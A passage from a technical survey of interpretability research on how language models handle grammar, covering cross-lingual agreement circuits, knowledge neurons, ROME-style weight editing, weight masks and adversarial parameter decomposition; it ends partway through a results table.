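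*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* also reports a corresponding head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. The English and Spanish circuits do differ, since the feedforward part of layer 17 contributes more in Spanish and contains neurons that favour non-English verb forms. The two languages are also related and mark number on nouns in similar ways.

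### Agreement in less similar languages

Across languages, Kryvosheieva and colleagues had only compared which units respond to agreement errors. Two later studies intervened in the models.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in six models across 29 languages. They asked the models directly for a verb form, with prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb ... in present tense: she". They mapped the effect of every head in each language and measured how well the maps correlated. The maps for the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject were more similar to each other than to the maps for the four languages whose verbs do not. English verbs change only in the third person singular ("she walks"), and the English map became more similar to the maps for languages with full conjugation only in those cases.

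The English result is the most informative, because the prompt's vocabulary and layout stay the same while the need for agreement changes. However, a prompt that names the task and gives the infinitive resembles a grammar exercise. Some of the heads may help with such exercises but do little in ordinary sentences, where the subject can also be far from the verb.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used DAS on ordinary sentences to train directions for number agreement, pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and filler-gap questions. They tested these directions across 15 languages in four models, though not every language had all three constructions. Directions from one language worked better in other languages than in the controls, which included unrelated next words and the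 other two constructions. At all nine sentence positions tested, directions transferred less well between languages that differed more in syntax.

To address the charge of overfitting, they also tested the directions for agreement and filler-gap questions with next words that were not in the training data. The directions still mostly worked better than in the controls. This test is milder than Kumon and Yanaka's because the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Still, overfitting to English words would not easily explain an effect in Bulgarian, which uses a different alphabet. Since the sentences match across languages, a direction could rely on words that are translations of each other, but it's less obvious why its effect would then depend on how similar the languages' syntax is.

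### Shared features for number, gender and tense

Languages can also share representations of grammatical categories without sharing a complete circuit. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained probes to detect categories such as plural number or past tense in up to 23 languages, then identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same category. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

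Removing all features shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. But Brinkmann and colleagues had selected the features for their influence on these same probes, so a large drop was likely. The autoencoders were also trained mostly on English text, so they may have few features specific to other languages, which would make the overlap look larger.

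A translation experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the features. Setting one feature to a multiple of its normal maximum often changed the number, tense or gender in the translation and mostly left the other grammatical categories unchanged. For some categories, changing one feature was not enough. The right multiple varied by language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

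### Word order before language

Translation allows a different test because the model has to choose word order as well as words. French puts most adjectives after the noun ("voiture verte", green car), while Dutch puts them before it ("rode stoel", red chair). *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes patching between a prompt that asks for "I saw the green car" in French and one that asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch. Both prompts include the translation up to the article, so the next word should be "voiture" in French and "rode" in Dutch.

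The researchers copied the Dutch prompt's residual stream into the French run, one layer at a time. When they copied an early layer in Llama 3 8B, the model still predicted "voiture" (car). From layer 14 it predicted "verte", the French word for green, so the adjective now came before the noun. From layer 17 the language changed too, and the model predicted "groene", the Dutch word for green. From layer 19 the content also changed, and it predicted "rode", the Dutch word for red.

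The table shows the largest average increase in probability for each kind of word across all the language pairs in the noun-phrase test, and the layer where it occurred.

| Model | New word order only | New word order and language | New word order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 2 points (layer 7) | 12 points (layer 12) | 23 points (layer 19) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 10 points (layer 11) | 52 points (layer 19) | 65 points (layer 31) |
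| Llama 3 8B | 9 points (layer 14) | 21 points (layer 16) | 55 points (layer 25) |

The researchers repeated the test with the order of subject, verb and object and with the position of verbs like "must". The same sequence appeared in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. In the ninth, the test of subject, verb and object in Llama 3, word order and language changed in the same layer. The effect on word order alone was small in every combination and practically zero for mGPT in two of the three tests.

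In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, one attention head accounted for most of its layer's effect on word order (head 25 in layer 14 and head 0 in layer 15, respectively). The researchers replaced the head's output with its average for another target language. This slightly shifted the model's preference between noun and adjective when that language had a different word order, but changed little when the order was the same. In mGPT, several heads contributed, and the strongest also affected the choice of language. The averages for languages with the same word order were no more alike than the rest, so the heads do not seem to represent word order in a format shared across languages, whereas Gemma's agreement head does represent number that way.

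These experiments measure word order only by whether the next word expresses the adjective or the noun, and the model could select between them without representing the order of the whole phrase. In the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the most likely next word was often English but already had the right part of speech for the target language, such as "apple" for French and "red" for German. These models therefore determine which part of the phrase comes next before they select a word in the target language.

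### Which rules share components

Of these rules, number agreement has the strongest evidence of shared components across languages. Gemma uses the same head, neuron and direction for English and Spanish, and the direction found in one language controls the verb in the other. For filler-gap dependencies, the evidence is strong across English constructions because the same few heads matter in each. The evidence across languages comes from DAS directions, and no one has yet shown that the same heads are involved. Languages also share features for number, gender and tense in the middle layers, but it is less certain how much the models rely on them. The contexts that allow polarity items do not appear to share a mechanism, at least in English.

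Even when constructions or languages share an attention head, the weights that supply it with information may differ. In "It was the man that the boss scared", the model has to identify "the man" as a filler, which is a different task from recognising "who". Spanish plurals likewise need their own token vectors. The sharing found so far is mostly in the middle of the computation, after the model has processed the particular words and before it predicts the next one.

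## Editing grammar by changing neurons and weights

If a model stores a rule in particular weights, changing those weights should change the rule. The two best-known methods for such edits, knowledge neurons and rank-one editing, were designed to edit facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". Researchers later tried both on grammar.

### Finding the neurons behind a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the feedforward neurons that express a given fact in BERT. They gave the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron at the gap with integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value w̄ and adds up the effects on the answer:

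score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is αw̄, and the derivative is the rate at which this probability changes with the activation. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps. Since only one neuron varies, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 40% normally and 30% with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.10.

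For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest. They then kept only the neurons shared by most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. This was meant to remove neurons for syntax or particular words, which they regarded as false positives. They adjusted the required share of prompts until there were two to five neurons per fact on average, so the small number is partly a result of the method.

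Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The first result is unsurprising, because the score already measures the effect of setting a neuron to zero. The neurons' activations on sentences from a web search provide more independent evidence. They averaged 0.485 on sentences that mention both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mention only the first.

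### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes a whole weight matrix instead of a few neurons. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began with causal tracing, the form of patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores activations one place at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring middle-layer feedforward outputs at the subject's last token, such as the end of "Space Needle", raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. The researchers proposed that these feedforward layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

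ROME treats the output weights of one such layer as a memory. Let k be the list of the layer's neuron activations and W the matrix of their output weights, so that the layer adds Wk to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher needs two vectors:

- The key k\* is the average of the neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle" after various random openings.
- The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris". A search finds it, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".

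The edit then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C describes which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. For the key k\*, the new matrix gives exactly v\*. For any other list of activations k, the output changes by

r (v\* − Wk\*), with r = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

If r is 0.02 for "Eiffel Tower", the output for that subject moves by only 2% of the change made for "Space Needle". The edit therefore applies to one subject by design. It can also slightly alter every weight in the matrix, so a successful edit does not identify a small set of neurons.

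### Two number neurons in BERT

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied both methods to grammar. They searched for knowledge neurons as before, but replaced the fact with a grammatical choice, such as "those" or "that" in "Carl cures __ horses". They took 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun from BLiMP's sentences and tested each in 1,000 different sentences.

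Neuron 1094 in layer 9 (the layers are numbered 0 to 11) appeared in every combination with "these" or "those" and in none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared in most combinations with "this" or "that" and in none with "these" or "those". The search found the same two neurons when the noun had an irregular plural or an adjective before it.

Silencing the plural neuron affected more than the four words used to find it. It lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "two", "both" and "several", and raised that of most singular ones. It also significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually precedes a plural one. The probabilities of words such as "any" and "all" changed too, though less. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds partly to which words tend to occur together.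 The singular neuron had weaker effects, except on "unique", "single" and "sole".

Silencing the neurons rarely changed which word the model preferred:

| Type of sentence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Regular noun ("those horses") | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular noun ("those oases") | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Adjective and regular noun ("these gray books") | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective and irregular noun ("that purple octopus") | 97.4% | 95.4% |

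Both results can be true because a probability can change a lot without reversing the model's choice. If "those" starts out 100 times as probable as "that", a tenfold drop in this ratio still leaves it 10 times as probable. Most of the model's preference for the right form must therefore come from the rest of the model. The method has a similar weakness with facts. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which it changed the model's answer in 2% to 48% of cases.

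Another result suggests that the two neurons do not contain the agreement rule. The rule also requires the noun to fit the determiner, as in "Phillip was lifting this mouse". When the model had to choose the noun, the search returned much longer lists, with more than 20 neurons each for regular singular and plural nouns, and neither of the two neurons was among them. The two neurons seem to help select determiners and similar words for a noun whose number the model has already identified.

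In the smallest GPT-2, the search found the same five neurons for singular verbs in four sets of BLiMP sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In two of these sets, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. All five neurons are in the last two layers. This resembles the circuit in Pythia-1B, where an attention head supplies the subject's number and a few late neurons then raise the scores of verb forms.

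### Whether facts and grammar are stored alike

Niu and colleagues found most of their grammatical neurons in BERT's top layers, where Dai and colleagues had found the neurons for facts. They see this as refuting the view that syntax comes in lower layers than meaning. However, both studies measured neurons only at the gap, where the model produces the answer, which may favour late layers. Neurons in earlier layers could mark the noun as plural at the noun itself, and the search would miss them. The result therefore does not contradict probing studies that find information about sentence structure in the middle layers.

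They also compared how consistently the same neurons contribute from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 (unrelated patterns) to 1 (identical patterns). In BERT, determiner-noun agreement scored between 0.55 and 0.67, within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for different kinds of fact. They suggest the model may use one mechanism for both agreement and facts. But in GPT-2, agreement scored only 0.15 to 0.24, lower than every kind of fact they tested. Even similar scores would be weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because two unrelated mechanisms can be equally consistent.

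### Why the edit for "authors" did not reach "pilots"

In their main grammatical test of ROME, Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also continued "The authors near the dancers" with "is", but it still continued "The pilots near the dancers" with "are". The researchers present this as a worked example and give no success rate, but the formula for ROME explains both outcomes.

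GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations at "authors" can't depend on whether taxi drivers or dancers come later. The key is therefore identical in both sentences, so the edit must have the same effect at that word. "Pilots" produces different neuron activations, and ROME is built to leave the output for other keys almost unchanged. The edit's failure to carry over to "pilots" shows that ROME did not edit a general agreement rule, but the model may still have one, because the method would probably have left "pilots" alone in either case.

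ROME may also make its edits in the wrong place for agreement. The method was motivated by a pattern in which feedforward layers are active first, at the subject, and attention is active later. Niu and colleagues did not find this pattern when they traced agreement in GPT-2 XL. For subject-verb agreement, attention effects were strongest around layer 25 and feedforward effects in layers 30 to 35.

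These results support Niu and colleagues' main practical conclusion, that changing only feedforward weights is not enough and that researchers should study the whole circuit behind a decision. In Pythia-1B, an edit meant to apply to many subjects could target the agreement circuit's attention head, which uses a single direction for number across many subjects. Reversing the part of the head's weights that carries this direction would affect "authors" and "pilots" alike, though a weaker route through another head might partly undo the change. Kumon and Yanaka have already improved performance on several constructions at once by amplifying three attention heads, and a hand edit of small parts of weight matrices extends this approach.

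Some knowledge may need edits in several places. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studies rules that a model can express as a formula, a description or a concrete instance. It traces formulas and descriptions to earlier layers and instances to middle layers. Editing the two groups of layers separately changed such rules more consistently than standard methods did. These are not rules of grammar, but the result shows that an edit in one place may fail only because it was incomplete.

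### The dispute over "knowledge"

Niu and colleagues go further and argue that feedforward layers store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more or less likely in certain contexts, rather than knowledge. Part of their case comes from editing facts. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, a model that knows this should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The editing method ROME changed the edited statement in at least 96% of cases, but the reversed statement followed only about a quarter of the time in GPT-2 XL and about a third of the time in Llama 2. A model edited to send people with a toothache to a lawyer still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.

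Other studies support this doubt about facts. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that many facts have no fixed set of neurons, because the neurons vary with the wording of the question. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested the knowledge-neuron claims on GPT-2 and found neurons that direct processing rather than store facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that the usual tests leave out negative examples. An edit meant to change Canada's capital to Rome could simply make "Rome" more likely whenever the capital comes up, even in a sentence that says what the capital is not. When the researchers added tests with negation and fact-checking, they found that even leading methods often relied on such shortcuts.

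Whether any of this counts as knowledge also depends on the standard. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a weaker one, tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written in it as a separate item, and merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour happens to fit. Tacit knowledge lies between the two and has three conditions:

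- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- One internal cause is responsible for all the cases that belong together in meaning. For example, the same part of the system should produce "Paris" for every question about where the Eiffel Tower is.
- The inputs that belong together share some property that sends them to this common cause.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding replies that similar representations are enough and that a language model's word vectors provide them. For the second condition, Budding relies on ROME, whose edits carry over to paraphrases and mostly leave other facts unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary and accepts that tracing may not reliably find the common cause. The failures with reversed statements and synonyms weaken the evidence further,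 because they suggest that the cause is shared by fewer cases than the meaning of the fact requires.

Budding discusses facts, but the second condition can also apply to grammar. If the model had memorised each subject separately, with its own weights for choosing a verb, an edit for "authors" could never affect "pilots". The attention head in Pythia-1B is evidence against this, because patching the same direction changes the verb after many subjects. Agreement may therefore meet the condition better than the facts that ROME edits, although ROME can't show this.

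"Scattered" illustrates a problem raised by the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone can tell which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit the speaker's behaviour. "Use this word with plural nouns" and "use this word where it is common" usually give the same result. Davies proposes intervening on the causes inside the system to tell them apart. In BERT, silencing the plural neuron affected true plural determiners most but also affected "scattered", so the intervention did not clearly favour either rule. Niu and colleagues are right that the neuron does not match the linguistic category exactly, which is a good reason not to call it the rule. However, a common cause elsewhere in the model could still fit the category better.

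### Finding a fact and finding where to edit it

Hase and colleagues showed that in GPT-J, the tracing result for a particular fact is almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. ROME's success therefore doesn't confirm, as it once seemed to, that tracing had found where facts are stored. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 still changed them. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

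One possible reason is that tracing restores an old fact, while the edit inserts a new one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing the fact, strengthening it and making the model state it even with noise added to the subject, as in tracing. For these edits, the tracing results still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle feedforward layer could hold any fact. If that is right, tracing shows which activations carry the information in the existing model, and editing shows where new weights could produce a different answer.

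Results from 2026 are more varied. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing put the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but they make it hard to say that a single layer stores the fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and found that tracing, gradients and ablation agreed on where these models recall facts. In one such model, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across layers (a correlation of 0.98), but in another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits also worked well in later layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that in models that process speech, edits worked better at layers and words with stronger tracing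 effects.

These positive results do not necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues. A correlation across layers can arise because some layers matter more for facts in general, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact in GPT-J helps to choose the layer to edit for that fact. None of these studies covers grammar, and there is not yet a comparable test of whether tracing predicts the best place to edit it.

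### Learning from one simple example

Another way to edit a model is to retrain it on a few examples, so that training determines which weights change. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on one simple example of each desired behaviour and tested them on more complex text. Their syntactic task uses rare verbs that models often inflect wrongly. One training example is "The pilots screen incoming flight data", with "screens" as the wrong form, and one test sentence is "The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries frequently." An edit succeeds on a test sentence if the right continuation becomes more than 16 times as probable as the wrong one.

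The researchers also limited how much editing could raise the model's prediction error on ordinary text, to 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. They compared three methods on a small Backpack language model, which gives each word several "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. The first method retrained all the weights, the second, LoRA, added low-rank changes to the feedforward matrices, and the third retrained only about ten sense vectors per example. Before editing, the model succeeded on 56.4% of the syntactic tests. The table shows the improvement in percentage points.

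| Largest allowed rise in error | All weights | LoRA | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16.7 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.01% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 15.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

The three methods do about equally well under the loosest limit on changes to the rest of the model. They differ only when the rest of the model has to stay nearly the same, so a success score means little without a measure of the damage an edit does elsewhere in the model.

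Hewitt and colleagues also tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several feedforward layers. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, it raised success on countries' capitals by 21.0 points when the researchers marked the subject for it, but lowered success on the syntactic task by 0.2 points. LoRA, which also changed only feedforward weights, was the best method on average for the Pythia models and substantially improved results on the syntactic task, among others. Changing feedforward weights can evidently correct agreement for particular verbs, even if those weights do not contain the whole rule.

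The test sentences use the same verbs as the training examples, so the task does not show that an edit can teach or change a rule. The model could already handle agreement in many cases and may have learned only how to inflect "screen". Also, sense vectors belong to individual words, and standard transformers don't have them.

Hewitt and colleagues also took the difference between the edited and unedited Backpacks' predictions and added it to the predictions of GPT-J, which is 35 times larger. Under the strictest limit, this raised GPT-J's success rates by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for retraining it. GPT-J improved without any change to its weights, which is perhaps the clearest sign that a successful edit need not show where a model stores anything.

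### Tests for an edit of a rule

An edit to a grammatical rule should work with new words and in new constructions, without causing damage elsewhere. Suppose a researcher wants a model to use singular verbs with plural subjects, and edits it using only the example "The authors near the taxi drivers is". The following tests would show whether the rule itself has changed.

| Test | Example | Expected result |
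|---|---|---|
| New subject | "The pilots near the dancers" | "is" |
| Invented noun | "The wugs" | "is" |
| No plural noun | "Anna and Tom" | "is" |
| New verb | "The authors" with "write" or "writes" | "writes" |
| New construction | "The authors that the dancer likes" | "is" |
| Singular subject | "The author near the taxi drivers" | "is", as before |
| Other agreement | "these authors", "The authors blamed themselves" | no change |
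| Ordinary text | Wikipedia articles | almost the same prediction error |

For the first five tests, the model's preferred verb has to change, because the probabilities may shift while the model still follows the old rule. Singular subjects are a weak test of this edit because "is" was already correct for them. The researcher should therefore also try the opposite edit, from "is" to "are" after singular subjects, and check that plural subjects keep "are".

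Testing other kinds of agreement can help locate what an edit changed. If the edited model also writes "this authors" instead of "these authors", the edit has probably changed how the model marks the noun's number. If only the verb changes, the edit more likely affects a later step. It may be impossible to separate these cases cleanly, though, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share many units.

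A permanent edit to the weights also affects every token that uses them, with no check on whether the change is appropriate. Schiffman reversed grammatical number in generated text by changing activations along a single direction, but only if "is", "are", "was" and "were" had enough combined probability. A direction that works well for steering with this check could still do damage as a weight edit.

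To support a claim about location, the researcher would also have to show that equally large edits elsewhere in the model, chosen with the same effort, fail these tests.

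## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

A successful edit shows that new weights can change a behaviour, but it does not identify the weights that originally produced the behaviour. Some researchers therefore divide the trained weights into parts instead of editing them, and test which parts a task depends on.

### Masks that keep only some weights

The simplest way to divide the weights is to sort them into those to keep and those to remove. The researcher freezes the model and trains a mask that multiplies each weight by 1 to keep it or by 0 to remove it. The researcher trains the mask so that the model can still perform a chosen task, with a penalty for each weight kept.

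Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used masks to test whether a network splits agreement into steps. They trained BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, to pick the odd one out of four sentences. In one version of the task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and in the fourth either the subject or the verb was plural. To solve every case, the model has to recognise both singular subjects and singular verbs. The researchers trained a separate mask for each step. If the model handles the steps separately, the weights selected by the subject mask should solve the cases with a plural subject but not those with a plural verb, and the model without those weights should do the reverse.

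The results for sentences followed this pattern, and the separation was more reliable in models that started from BERT's pretrained weights than in models trained on the task from scratch. But the researchers had to specify the two steps in advance, and they had trained the models for this puzzle. They also avoided dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training, because dropout makes networks more robust to losing a set of weights. The steps may therefore be harder to separate in an ordinary language model. A search over masks can also mislead, because networks with random weights gave similar results in at least one of the study's image tasks.

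A second study, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), applied masks to GPT-2. Circuit probing examines one attention or feedforward layer at a time, training a mask over the columns of the layer's matrices until the layer's outputs form two clusters, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. The researchers then check whether one example from each cluster is enough to classify new sentences, and remove the selected columns to see whether the model needs them.

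An arithmetic task shows the advantage of circuit probing over ordinary probes. A small model learned to compute a² + b (modulo 113), which does not require b². Ordinary probes still read b² from the model's activations with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing reached 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the smallest GPT-2, circuit probing's clearest results for agreement were in the attention part of layer 6. When Lepori and colleagues removed the circuit, the model became much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", even in sentences with two nouns between the subject and the verb, although the training sentences had only one. Removing the same number of other columns at random did no such damage. The circuit for reflexive pronouns ("the consultants injured themselves") was in the same layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the method found a circuit for reflexives but none for agreement.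 The larger model may still have one, because the method can't show that a computation is absent, and a search within one layer would miss a computation spread over several.

Masks are also limited in principle because they place each weight or column either inside or outside the circuit, even though a single weight can contribute to several functions.

### Dividing a matrix into overlapping pieces

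A matrix can also be the sum of several matrices of the same size, which allows each weight to be divided among them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this approach in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a subcomponent, and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. When the matrix receives an activation vector x, a subcomponent measures how far x points in the direction v and adds that multiple of u to the output:

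uvᵀx = (v · x) u

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate functions that are in superposition.

The same matrix can be split into subcomponents in many ways. For example, the matrix that leaves a pair of numbers (a, b) unchanged is the sum of one subcomponent that passes on a and another that passes on b. It is also the sum of one that adds the average of a and b to both outputs and another that adds half their difference, (a − b)/2, to the first output and subtracts it from the second. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split.

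VPD chooses between such versions by how the model uses the weights. It looks for subcomponents that the model needs on as few inputs as possible. A second network estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 (the model would give the same output without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). Each subcomponent then receives a multiplier

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, m equals r, and the model's output should stay the same whether the subcomponent is absent, half present or fully present.

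This condition has to hold for every combination of multipliers. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a simple test. VPD has to count both as important because removing only one changes the score.

No one can test every combination, so training picks some values of r at random and finds others by following the gradient toward the values that change the model's predictions most. The method is called adversarial because of this search. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates to reduce the changes in predictions. It also penalises high importance and subcomponents that are important on many tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues added the second penalty because a rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated functions. Some of their subcomponents seemed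 to do one thing when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

VPD had two predecessors, both tested mainly on toy models. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced the idea of dividing a network into rarely used parts that add up to its weights. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, added the importance network and used random ablations. Other researchers had applied this second method to a single layer of GPT-2, but not to a whole language model.

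### Ten thousand subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million weights and four layers, numbered 0 to 3. They decomposed all 24 attention and feedforward matrices. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 were important at any one token.

The number of subcomponents in use does not seem to depend on how many the researchers provide. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, networks trained to imitate feedforward layers with readable features, used more features whenever more were available. VPD's stable count is good evidence that its subcomponents reflect some structure in the model.

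The method leaves out the token vectors and the output matrix, which hold more than half of this model's weights and could contain much of its information about individual words. Based on its reported dimensions, the importance network has more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model. So the conditions under which the model needs a subcomponent may be complex, even though each subcomponent is simple.

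The decomposition is only approximate. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero at each token, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

### Attention to the last boundary

If the query and key matrices are both sums of subcomponents, an attention score is a sum over pairs of them. Before the softmax, and leaving out a constant, the score between positions i and j in head h is

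Σ over c and k of (v_c · xᵢ) (u_cʰ · R u_kʰ) (v_k · xⱼ)

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and k over the key subcomponents. The superscript h marks the part of u that belongs to head h, and R adjusts the product for the distance between the positions. The first and last factors depend on the text, but the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. A researcher can therefore use the weights to find which pairs of subcomponents could affect attention, and in which heads.

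In layer 1, a query subcomponent that is important on 96.7% of tokens combines with a key subcomponent for commas, full stops, brackets, line breaks and some words like "and". The pair increases attention to these boundaries in most of the layer's six heads, at different distances. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 to boundaries a few tokens back, and head 2 only weakly to very recent ones. Studying one head at a time would show only part of this behaviour.

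Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the information helps the model close brackets and continue lists. Their analysis of "< u , v >" gives this some support. The boundary subcomponent is among those the model needs at "<" to predict ">" after "v". Removing the layer's relevant output subcomponents at "v" lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. But this also removed information that reached "v" through other pairs, so it does not isolate the effect of attention to boundaries. Most of these boundaries also appear in the text as punctuation, and the pair doesn't show that the model recognises a boundary without punctuation, such as the end of the subject in "The keys to the cabinet are".

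### A detector for "there is" and "it is"

Another query subcomponent in layer 1 responds to most copulas, which are verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains" that link a subject to a description. The model usually needs this subcomponent only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, because it interacts strongly with just two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

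To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the query subcomponent reads 4 at "is" and the middle factor is 0.5. If the key subcomponent reads 3 at "there", the pair adds 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 to the attention score. If the key subcomponent reads only 0.1 at "he", the pair adds 0.2, and removing the query subcomponent would make almost no difference.

Linguists distinguish the "there" that introduces something, as in "There is a problem", from the "there" that refers to a place. They also distinguish the "it" that refers to nothing, as in "It is unusual", from the "it" that refers to something, as in "It is mine". The detector responds to both kinds of "it is". It also produces false matches in some texts, where a copula attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

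These errors suggest that the detector relies on which words occur and roughly how far apart they are, not on whether "it" is the subject of the verb. Like the plural neuron in BERT, which also responded to "scattered", the detector matches a linguistic category only approximately. Later layers may correct the false matches, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not study what those layers do with the information. They note that the model may be too small, or layer 1 too early, for a cleaner detector.

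This detector is mostly in head 3, with a weaker contribution from head 5, whereas attention to boundaries in the same layer is spread across heads.

### Six subcomponents or 150

To follow a whole prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues used the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this one prediction, so that unnecessary subcomponents would drop out. This left 150 subcomponents when they used the adversarial search and only six when they didn't.

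The six subcomponents form two short paths. In the first, two subcomponents in layer 0's feedforward matrices respond to "princess". Attention in layer 3 then carries information about female gender to "lost" through one value subcomponent and one output subcomponent. Removing this output subcomponent from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the second path, two feedforward subcomponents in layer 2 respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown."

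This looks like a complete explanation, but it fails the adversarial test:

| Subcomponents outside the graph | Probability of "her" with 150 | Probability of "her" with six |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Present in random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Present in the most harmful amounts found | 0.443 | under 0.0005 |

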